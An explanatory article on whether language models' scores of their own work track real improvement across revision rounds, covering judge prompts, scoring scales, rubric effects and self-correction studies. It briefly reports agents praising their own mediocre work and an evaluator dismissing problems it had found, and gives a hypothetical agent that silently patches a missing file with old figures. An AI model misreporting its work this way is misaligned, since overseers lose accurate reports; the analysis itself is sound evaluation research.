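# How reliable AI systems' scores of their own work are across rounds of revision

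## What a model's score of its own work is, and what would make it reliable

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in response to instructions. It can also grade text, and the grade it gives its own output is its self-score. Developers use self-scores mostly in revision. The model drafts something, grades the draft, lists its faults, rewrites it and grades the new version. Developers then treat a rising grade as evidence that the rewriting helped. The strength of that evidence depends on what affects the grade, which could be the quality of the work, the wording of the request for a grade, the fact that the model is grading itself, or merely the fact that another round has passed.

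### The loop and where it runs

A model receives a task $x$ and writes a first version, $y_0$. To score $y_0$, the model receives it with a scoring prompt, which is everything else in the model's input: the instruction, the scale, often a rubric (the written criteria), and perhaps the earlier conversation. The model generates a number the same way it generates any other text, and rewording the rubric alone can change that number. Next, the model writes a criticism of $y_0$. It then receives the task, the old version and the criticism, writes $y_1$, and scores that too. Each pass from one version to the next is a revision round.

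Madaan and colleagues gave the loop its standard form in 2023 with a method called Self-Refine. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as two alternating calls to a single model $M$, where $f_t$ is the feedback in round $t$:

$$f_t = M(x,\ y_{t-1};\ \text{feedback prompt})$$

$$y_t = M(x,\ y_{t-1},\ f_t;\ \text{refine prompt})$$

The calls repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the output seems to have stopped improving. This kind of revision is called self-refinement because the model gets nothing from outside except the task and the prompts. It needs no extra training. If the model also gets test results or a person's comments, it has external feedback. Self-Refine is still a common baseline, but it does not always help. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of it on five reasoning tasks. GPT-4o's mean accuracy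 rose from 34% to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69% to 61%. Because revision can make answers worse, a useful self-score has to be able to go down.

Some newer versions link the steps more closely. In *CriticGen* (2026), the model scores its answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, suggests a fix and rewrites, all under one rubric made for that task. This keeps the criticism relevant to the score, but if the rubric leaves out a fault, the model is likely to miss it at every step.

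Coding agents, models that write and run software over many steps, now use the loop routinely. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) described an OpenAI product for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and repeats the process until every agent reviewer approves. People may review the changes but don't have to. Anthropic offers its customers a similar loop, described in *Define outcomes*, a page of its developer documentation. The customer supplies a rubric, a grader marks the work against each criterion, and the agent revises and resubmits, for three iterations by default and twenty at most. The grader works in a separate context window so that the main agent's earlier choices don't influence it. Anthropic gave another reason for separating the roles in an engineering post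 about agents that code for hours. It found that its agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

Writing tools differ in whether the model that writes a draft also reviews it. Google describes its Deep Research tool, which compiles reports from web searches, as critiquing its own report in several passes. Microsoft's Researcher can have one model write the draft and a second review and refine it, as gauravanand (2026) explained in a Microsoft community post.

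Self-scores have also moved into training, where they matter for longer than one draft. In reinforcement learning a model produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, covers tasks that no simple program can check. For these, the network in training also serves as the reward model and grades answers with the help of rubrics. *AudioRSI* (2026) applies a related idea to models that reason about sound. A copy of the model compares each of its $K$ candidate lines of reasoning with the other $K-1$, and the average result becomes a self-critique reward:

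$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ rewards a correct answer, $\alpha$ is set to 1, and the self-critique term separates lines of reasoning that earn the same outcome reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as production models that, like DeepSeek's, have rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, though this use is often only partly documented. A model trained on its own scores learns any systematic error in them.

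### Five properties of a score

Here $q_t$ is the true quality of version $t$ and $s_t$ is the model's own score for it, both from 0 to 100. Calling $s_t$ reliable could mean at least five things, and a score can be reliable in some of these senses but not others.

One requirement for a reliable score is that its level is correct. The score gap, $g_t = s_t - q_t$, is positive when the model overrates its work. The level matters whenever there is a threshold, such as a rule that the agent may submit anything it scores above 80.

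To pick the best of several drafts, someone needs scores that rank better drafts above worse ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding 15 points to every score would make accurate scores too high without changing the AUROC.

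In a revision loop the property of most interest is the correct response to change: whether $s_t - s_{t-1}$ follows $q_t - q_{t-1}$. A line of algebra connects this to the gap:

$$(s_t - s_{t-1}) - (q_t - q_{t-1}) = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

A model's self-score tracks changes in quality perfectly if the gap between the score and the true quality stays constant, however large that gap is. A model that overrates everything it writes by 20 points can still show whether a revision helped, but a model whose overrating grows each round is unreliable for this, even if it starts out accurate. Good discrimination, the ability to tell better work from worse, doesn't guarantee that a model can judge revisions either. Researchers often measure it over answers to many different tasks, some excellent and some very poor, while two successive versions of one draft may differ by only a paragraph.

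Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how seven judges (models that grade text) respond to small edits. The judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence allowed. Some edits altered only the surface, such as the formatting or the order of clauses. Others made the claim bolder, for example by deleting a hedge or extending a finding to a new domain. Three human annotators decided which edits really changed the claim. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the surface edits, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim, and after only 21% of deleted hedges. The experiment used a cut-off to turn graded scores into verdicts, so a score that moved slightly without crossing the cut-off counted as no response, which may explain some of the missed changes. None of the judges was grading its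 own writing, so any effect of authorship on scores would be in addition to these errors.

A score is repeatable if the same grader, scoring the same output twice, gives two numbers that are close. The variation between them is grader noise. The last of the five properties is validity, which means that the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Specialists in measurement use "reliability" to mean repeatability alone, which can be confusing because in ordinary speech a reliable score would have all five properties.

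### Why a repeatable score can be invalid

Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run large writing assessments for schools, give the example of a ten-word spelling test in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). Any two markers will agree on the result, but it is weak evidence of how well the pupil writes. An AI judge that measured only essay length would be even more repeatable.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of measurement error in model judges. Random error differs from one grading to the next, so averaging many gradings shrinks it. Systematic error is the same every time. If a model gives five extra points for confident phrasing, the average of a hundred gradings will be precise but still five points too high. In the extreme case, a judge gives the same score whatever it grades, which Chen and colleagues compare to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They also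 prove that steadiness under irrelevant edits sets no upper or lower limit on sensitivity to relevant ones, so a developer can't tell from a judge's steadiness whether it detects improvement.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating models that was meant to count the falsehoods a model asserted. The judge instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake was marked as hallucinating. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when their labels went through the same scoring. Better judges would not have helped, because the fault was in the question they were asked. The error was also correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. The same problem can occur in revision loops. If each round makes a text longer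 and the rubric rewards length, the score will rise every round and be highly repeatable, whether or not the quality improves.

### What can stand in for true quality

Researchers can't observe true quality, $q_t$, directly, so to check a self-score they need a reference measure, an outside standard that stands in for $q_t$. Each kind of reference measure can be wrong in its own way.

Tests are the most objective outside standard, where they exist, but they check only the behavior they exercise. Anthropic's engineer asked a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The application looked about right, but its characters did not respond to any input. A test that only loaded the page would have passed. The fuller system had a separate evaluator that clicked through the running program and checked 27 criteria for the level editor alone, and it still missed bugs in deeply nested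 features that it had not tried out properly. Tests also stop being an outside standard if the model being scored writes them, as in the project that Lopopolo described, where Codex wrote both the tests and the product.

For essays or designs, the usual reference is human ratings, but people disagree. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two human judges choose the same piece of creative writing as the better one about 85% of the time, and that AI judges agree with humans 82–83% of the time. They found that most of the largest disagreements between humans and AI came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Human votes can also follow the surface of a text. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface form and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers, so a grader could agree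 with those votes fairly often without judging the content.

Checklists break quality into items that a person or a program can tick off. Anthropic's documentation recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy grades. Anthropic's sample rubric for valuing a company asks for five years of past revenue, stated assumptions and a sensitivity analysis, but a spreadsheet could contain all of these and still give a badly wrong valuation. The parts of the rubric that bear most on the valuation's quality use words such as "reasonable" and "justified", so grading them takes judgement and the grades are noisy again.

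Another model is the cheapest check on a model's score of its own work, and probably the weakest. Anthropic found that its separate evaluator still tended to rate text and code from other models generously. In early runs it would identify a real problem, give reasons to dismiss it and approve the work. Agreement between two models is evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore used three unrelated model families to write, check and judge the edits, and still had people decide which edits mattered.

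### Four versions of one piece of work

The following made-up example has a first draft and three revisions, and it assumes that true quality is known.

| Version | True quality | Self-score | Score gap | Change in quality | Change in self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 60 | 70 | 10 | | |
| Revision 1 | 66 | 76 | 10 | +6 | +6 |
| Revision 2 | 66 | 82 | 16 | 0 | +6 |
| Revision 3 | 64 | 88 | 24 | −2 | +6 |

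The model overrates its work by 15 points on average, and its self-scores have a correlation of about 0.55 with quality. Someone who saw only these two figures might reasonably conclude that the scores are too high but broadly track quality, and that subtracting 15 points would fix them.

Subtracting 15 points from each self-score would correct the average level and nothing else. The self-score rises by 6 every round, whether the revision improved the work, left it unchanged, or made it worse. A counter that started at 70 and added 6 per round, without reading the text, would produce the same four scores and the same correlation of 0.55. That correlation comes entirely from the first draft being the worst of the four and also having the lowest self-score. Changes in self-score can't be correlated with changes in quality, because the self-score changes by the same amount every round. A developer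 who checked only the first revision would be more badly misled, because in that round the self-score and the quality rose by exactly the same amount.

Someone who trusts the scores in this example loses only two points, by keeping the last version, worth 64, instead of one of the two earlier versions worth 66. Anthropic's engineer saw something similar with web designs, over runs of 5 to 15 rounds. The evaluator's scores generally rose, and later designs tended to be better as a whole, but the engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. This compares one person's taste with a separate evaluator's scores, so it is weak evidence of how often self-scores fail in this way.

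## How much of the score comes from the scoring prompt

Developers often pick the scoring prompt by habit, with a scale of 1 to 10 and a short description of each grade. A revision loop can still compare versions correctly if the prompt only shifts every score by the same amount, but it can keep the wrong version if the prompt changes which one scores higher.

### How a model produces a number

Language models write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a numeral. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software running the model picks one. When the model is about to give a score from 1 to 10, nearly all of the probability falls on the ten possible scores. The software may draw a score at random according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature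 controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

Either method throws information away. Suppose that a model assigns these probabilities to the scores of a first draft and its revision (the figures are made up):

| Version | Score 7 | Score 8 | Score 9 | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.8 |
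| Revision | 10% | 50% | 40% | 8 | 8.3 |

Greedy decoding gives both versions an 8, so the improvement disappears. With random sampling, the revision scores higher 51% of the time, ties 37% of the time and scores lower 12% of the time. The probability-weighted average, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, keeps the half-point difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that two different sets of probabilities can share the same most likely score, so reporting only that score discards a difference that the average can keep.

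Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted average score with the single likeliest score on pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. The weighted average identified the better response more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explained most of the gap. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied for 17% of the pairs in one test set, and the weighted average was right for 72% of those tied pairs. On a 99-point scale, the likeliest scores still tied for 20% of pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that probability-weighted scores usually do better than single ones.

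Many scoring prompts ask for an explanation before the grade. The explanation largely determines the score, so most of the randomness lies in which explanation the model writes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an explanation reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities over possible scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. A second run may still produce a different explanation and a different score. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, therefore treat each score as a random draw that depends on the written explanation, and they average complete runs. They also note that some items need many more runs than others, since a question about what makes a good leader leaves more room for disagreement than an arithmetic problem.

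### Favourite numbers and the top of the scale

Models use only a small part of the scoring scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. This is a narrow kind of self-score because it concerns only whether the answer is right. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. The ratings still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 depending on the model.

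When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' reports bunched more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's reports were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 available numbers are. Qwen3-30B went well outside the range in 21% of its reports. The researchers suspect that these patterns come from the frequency of round numbers in the models' training text.

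A model that habitually uses only a few scores can't report a small improvement. Its score may stay at 90 for three rounds and then jump to 95, and the size of that jump depends more on the gap between its usual scores than on how much the draft improved.

Crowding at the top makes this worse, because a draft that already has 10 out of 10 can't score higher after revision (a ceiling effect). In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026), four models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by models, and five were wrong. Given the same solutions and the same prompt, two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the range, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10. The prompt reserved a 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions, so lenient instructions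 can't explain the crowding.

Son and colleagues averaged 64 gradings of every solution. Despite the ceiling effect, the larger Qwen model's averages separated right solutions from wrong ones almost as well as the larger GPT-OSS model's, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.71. Averaging probably revealed small differences, such as 9.7 against 9.9, that a single grading would have recorded as two tens.

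Developers can choose another scale, but researchers disagree about which is best. Dai and Wang got the most informative confidence figures from a scale of 0 to 20, though the gain over 0 to 100 was modest for the strongest model. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six judges agreed with people most closely on a scale of 0 to 5 and least closely on 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues found that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset, which fits the other two results.

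Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each judge agreed with itself when the scale changed. Each judge graded the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the researchers converted the scores to a common range. If the choice of scale had no effect, the three sets of scores would match. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.95 when they rated how toxic a text was, but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. Each judge ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the mismatch is random variation that would occur even if the scale stayed the same.

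### Changing the prompt while keeping the response

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) held each response fixed and changed only the prompt. Five AI judges graded responses from 1 to 5 on four public test sets, at a temperature of 0. In the standard prompt, the rubric described the grades in order from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed or shuffled these descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score attached.

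Reordering or relabelling the rubric changed between 16% and 52% of scores, depending on the judge, the test set and the alteration, even though neither affects the rubric's meaning. For GPT-4o, generally the steadiest of the five judges, the range was 16–28%. Most of the changes were small. When the descriptions were listed from 5 down to 1, GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on the largest test set, by an average of about 1.2 points.

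Changing the scoring prompt can change the scores without making them worse. Li and colleagues checked how well each judge's ranking matched the human one on the two test sets that included human scores. Of the 40 rank correlations they report for reordered or relabelled rubrics, 39 are within 0.05 of the figure for the standard prompt. GPT-4o's correlation on the largest test set rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, when the grade descriptions came in random order.

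Reordering and relabelling also left most judges' overall distribution of scores largely unchanged, so many rises and falls must have cancelled out. Some responses therefore gained on others, whereas a judge that had simply become stricter would have lowered most of the scores it changed. Some of these changes may be noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites evidence that results can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0. Comparing a single run of each prompt can't separate that variation from an effect of the prompt.

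Reference answers had a larger effect. When the prompt included an answer worth 5, the judges changed 35–49% of their scores, and their rankings generally moved closer to the human ones, because the judges had something to compare the response with. A reference answer with a lower score was less helpful, and three of the five judges tended to give the response a similar score. A revision loop that shows a model its last version and that version's score supplies this kind of reference, so the new score may drift towards the old one regardless of what the revision changed.

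Son and colleagues made larger changes to the prompt and found a steadier ranking. They compared their own prompt with one for grading proofs from 0 to 7 and one for judging only whether the solution was correct. The scale of the scores changed with the prompt, but the order of the solutions changed little. With the two GPT-OSS judges, the rank correlations between prompts ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

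Conditions in this test were favourable. Each score averaged 64 gradings, which removes most of the noise in a single score. The researchers tested the judges that used much of the scale and left out the Qwen judges, whose scores bunched near 10. All three prompts asked about mathematical correctness, and the solutions ranged from fully right to plainly wrong. Two successive versions of an essay usually differ much less in quality.

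Different prompts can also agree on a ranking that is wrong. The larger GPT-OSS judge had an AUROC of 0.71, which means that when comparing a wrong solution with a right one, it ranked the wrong one higher nearly three times in ten, counting each tie as half an error. Its scores evidently reflected a stable feature of the solutions other than correctness. Of 112 wrong solutions it scored above average, 80 left out steps that a reader would need in order to check the argument, and many of these looked polished.

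### Predicting the verdict without the response

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the text of the rubric alone. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which clinicians had written specific criteria, such as naming a suitable drug and a correct starting dose. Four models wrote replies, and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each criterion as met or not met. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion, without seeing the conversation or the reply.

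The predictions had a balanced accuracy of between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" verdicts, and chance is 0.5. The predictions were also better than chance on a harder version of HealthBench and on a separate set of research questions. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge had marked as not met.

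Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so this doesn't show that the judge ignored the replies. Suppose that 90% of replies recommend seeing a doctor and 10% give a correct dose. A perfect judge would pass the criterion about the doctor 90% of the time and fail the one about the dose just as often. Anyone who had seen enough past verdicts could then predict new ones with 90% accuracy without reading any replies. The word "not" could also be more common in criteria that replies actually fail. A better test would be to collect clinicians' verdicts as well, and check whether the text of a criterion predicts the judge's mistakes.

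Bagaria and colleagues recognised that the difficulty of the criteria might explain their result, and ran two further experiments. In one, they kept the criterion and reversed the reply. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reply meant to satisfy the criterion and a reply meant to violate it, and the judge marked both. In 493 valid pairs, the judge's verdicts came out as follows:

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
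|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying reply, failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying reply, passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge passed 59% of the replies written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, a difference of only about 20 percentage points. With a perfect judge and perfectly written replies, the difference would have been 100 points.

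In the other experiment, they kept the reply and reversed the criterion across 1,000 conversations. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases when the model Gemma had written the reply and in 32.2% when Llama had. These figures look worse than the 37.7%, but they are harder to interpret because an unchanged verdict can be correct. In 824 of the 832 Gemma cases where the verdict stayed the same, it was "not met" both times. If a criterion requires a reply to recommend antibiotics and the reversed criterion requires it to advise against them, a reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both.

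Both experiments depend on text that a small model wrote. The researchers inspected it by hand, but if some of the "violating" replies did not violate the criterion, the judge was right to pass them. The models also ran at a temperature of 1, so some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run with the same setup. The judge has only seven billion parameters and is much weaker than the models developers now use for revision. It graded only other models' replies, so the experiments can't show how a model grades its own.

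The low sensitivity is probably not limited to one small judge, however. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges, which also missed most of the edits that mattered, and people had checked those edits. The experiment with reversed replies is good evidence that a weak judge can respond too little to what it is grading. It doesn't show how much of the verdict came from the rubric's wording, because a judge that marks at random would also fail the test.

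### Separating the draft from the prompt

A simple model of a score makes it possible to say how much the prompt contributes. Let $s_{ijr}$ be the score that draft $i$ receives under prompt $j$ on run $r$. Then

$$s_{ijr} = \mu + D_i + P_j + I_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The draft effect $D_i$ is the amount by which draft $i$ scores above or below that average across all prompts. The prompt effect $P_j$ is the amount by which prompt $j$ raises or lowers every score. The interaction $I_{ij}$ is whatever prompt $j$ adds to draft $i$ in particular, and $e_{ijr}$ is grader noise. Messing uses a fuller version of this equation, with extra terms for the temperature and the choice of judge.

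In an example without noise, an AI system scores three drafts 8, 9 and 10 under a lenient prompt. The table shows two ways it might score the same drafts under a strict prompt.

| Draft | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt, same order | Strict prompt, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 5 |

If the strict prompt gives 5, 6 and 7, it scores every draft three points lower than the other prompt does. The overall average is 7.5, the prompt effects are +1.5 and −1.5, and the draft effects are −1, 0 and +1. The interaction is zero, so the prompt changes only the level of the scores, and draft C scores highest under both prompts.

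If the strict prompt gives 7, 6 and 5, the prompt effects are still +1.5 and −1.5, but each draft now averages 7.5 over the two prompts, so the draft effects are zero. The difference between A and C under either prompt is entirely interaction, so the order of the drafts depends on the prompt, as does the level of their scores.

In both cases the prompt effect accounts for 77% of the variation in the scores. A researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that the scores mainly reflect the prompt, and would miss the fact that one pair of prompts agrees completely about the drafts while the other pair disagrees completely. Comparing two versions under a single prompt shows why this matters:

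$$s_{2j} - s_{1j} = (D_2 - D_1) + (I_{2j} - I_{1j}) + \text{noise}$$

The prompt effect has dropped out, but the interaction remains. The prompt effect drops out only if the prompt stays the same from round to round, and the prompt changes if earlier drafts and feedback accumulate in the conversation where the model gives its scores.

The claim that a score "mainly reflects the prompt" can therefore mean two things. It can be about the level of the scores, meaning that prompt effects vary more than draft effects ($\sigma_P^2 > \sigma_D^2$). This matters to anyone who uses a pass mark or compares scores from different prompts. It can also be about the order of the drafts, meaning that interactions vary more than draft effects ($\sigma_I^2 > \sigma_D^2$). In a revision loop with a fixed prompt, only this second claim, if true, is a problem.

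The claim about level is often true, and a change of scale or a stricter rubric is enough to make it so. The claim about order has less support. With noise averaged out and prompts chosen at random from many that ask for the same thing, the correlation between the scores from two prompts should be about

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

The correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 that Son and colleagues found suggest that interactions between prompt and solution made up less than a tenth of the combined variance of solution effects and interactions, so the ranking depended mainly on the solutions. The same prompts could agree less on revisions. For example, if the draft effects have a variance of 9 and the interactions a variance of 1, the expected correlation is 0.9. Among versions of a single draft, the variance of the draft effects might fall to 1, and if the interactions stayed the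 same, the correlation would drop to 0.5. The interactions may well shrink too, since similar drafts should trigger the same quirks in a judge, but this needs measuring.

When two prompts rank drafts differently, the difference counts as an error only if the prompts ask for the same thing. A rubric that rewards detail should rank a long draft and a short one differently from a rubric that rewards brevity. For this reason, Messing varied only the wording and kept the rubric, answer format and scoring method fixed. In his study of 141 responses to safety tests, the wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from differences in how the wording affected each judge. Because these shares describe an average over all 141 responses, effects specific to single responses largely cancel out. The shares are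 therefore of little use for estimating how much rewording would change one draft's score.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and languages, the choice of prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, while the combination of strategy and judge explained 5.6%. For mathematics, the combination explained 30%. A prompt that produces lenient scores with one judge may produce strict scores with another, so a developer who changes the judge has to check the prompt again.

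Running one prompt many times doesn't reveal the interaction between prompt and response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges graded responses to 29 questions 50 times. Noise made up 44.7% of the variation in scores, and the study attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality. But with the prompt fixed, $D_i$ and $I_{ij}$ always appear together, so that 55.3% also includes any advantage the prompt gave to particular responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same objection to repeated gradings in general, since a developer who settles on one phrasing gets scores that reflect its quirks.

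Using many prompts once each has the opposite weakness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because the interaction can't be told apart from noise with only one run in each condition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a related check that separates judges that are mainly sensitive to the prompt from those that measure poorly under any prompt.

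To find out whether the prompt affects how a model ranks its own revisions, a developer would need to have it score several versions of one piece of work using several phrasings of the same rubric, and repeat each combination several times. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate. Four versions, five phrasings and three runs of each combination come to 60 gradings, fewer than Son and colleagues used to score a single solution.

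## Faults a model misses, and faults it leaves out of its report

Averaging many gradings over several phrasings makes a self-score less noisy, but it can't lower the score for a fault the model never finds. It also may not help if the model ran into a fault earlier and left it out of its report. For example, two agents might each have to total a company's sales from three regional files. One adds the first file twice and overlooks the third, doesn't notice the mistake, and scores its total at 95. The other gets an error message when it tries to open the third file, fills the gap with last year's figures, and reports a total without mentioning this. It also scores itself at 95, although the information about the fault was in the conversation. The first agent needs a better way of checking its work. A developer could find the second agent's problem by reading the log, or perhaps just by asking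 the agent.

### Why a second look often repeats the mistake

A model that reviews its own answer relies on the same knowledge and habits of reasoning that produced it. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A slip is an error in a step the model usually gets right, perhaps caused by the random draw of tokens, and solving the problem again usually exposes it. But when the model has a misconception, it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, so a second attempt usually repeats the error.

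In this made-up example, a model answers 200 questions twice, and each question has two possible answers. On half of the questions the model is right 90% of the time, so its errors are slips. On the other half it is right only 10% of the time. Two different answers to the same question count as a warning.

| Questions | First answer wrong | Warnings among these | First answer right | Warnings among these |
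|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slips | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 with misconceptions | 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| All 200 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 18 |

On the first hundred questions, the warning flags 90% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. Over all 200, it flags 18% of each, so it is useless. A developer who tested the warning on questions the model mostly gets right would trust it far too much.

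A model can sometimes check its work without repeating it. If it has solved an equation, it can substitute the solution back in, and if it has written a program, it can run it. Such checks may be easier than the original task and can fail in different ways from it. An essay's argument or a lawyer's choice of precedent seldom allows such a check, so reviewing it usually depends on much the same judgement as drafting it.

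Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that models are poor at finding faults in their own work in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

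Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same kind of loop, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. This rule prevents the loop from revising a right answer, so accuracy can't fall. The gain shows how well a model can revise its answers when something else detects its errors.

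Revision also appeared to help when the first prompt left out some of the requirements. On one writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 when the model received the full requirements only at the feedback stage. When the first prompt included them, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. These models are long out of date, but in newer experiments it is still difficult to tell better self-checking from better instructions.

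### Five turns, with and without guidance

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains. Mathematics made up 32% of the set, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%. The problems came from sources such as Korean university essay questions, the California bar exam and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The researchers had models draft most of the checklists from reference answers, then corrected them by hand. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and judged 96% appropriate. GPT-4.1 marked the responses, and a response passed only if it satisfied every item.

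Each model answered once and could then revise its answer up to four times. Without guidance, the models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final pass rate, 31.3%, 1.8 points above the rate for its first answers. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Across all 34 models, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6.

In the guided version, the model received the checklist items that its last response had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and reached 98.4% after four. Small models gained less, and Llama 3.1 8B ended at 30.1%. Lee and colleagues concluded that large models can usually repair a fault once they know about it, and that finding the fault is the bottleneck.

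The pass rate can hide partial progress, because it doesn't change when a revision takes a response from five satisfied items out of ten to nine. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the average share of satisfied items fell as well. The model also reasoned less when it revised, using about 70% fewer tokens than on its first attempt. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem on its first turn, but by the third it was mostly confirming that its existing solution was logically consistent, a check that can miss a wrong starting assumption.

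### What the guided models were told

An obvious objection to the conclusion about the bottleneck is that the guided models were given the same items that GPT-4.1 then used to grade them. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate of 98.4% shows that it can make a response satisfy a checklist when given the failed items, but not that the response improved in any way the checklist left out. Because the checklists came from reference answers, an item may also reveal part of the answer, such as the legal rule that an essay should have discussed.

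Another experiment by Lee and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They gave two models the complete checklist without marking which items the last response had failed.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| After the fifth turn, no guidance | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| After the fifth turn, complete checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| After the fifth turn, failed items only | 94.7% | 69.7% |

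Gemini gained 63.4 points from full guidance compared with no guidance. The checklist alone accounts for 44.5 of those points, or 70%, and for Llama the share is 67%. By this rough accounting, most of the benefit came from learning what the graders wanted. The remaining 19 points for Gemini and 21.5 for Llama came from learning which requirements the response had failed to meet, so they are a closer measure of the models' failure to detect faults. These figures are still large, and even with the full list of criteria and several chances to check its response against them, Gemini left at least one item unsatisfied in about a quarter of the problems.

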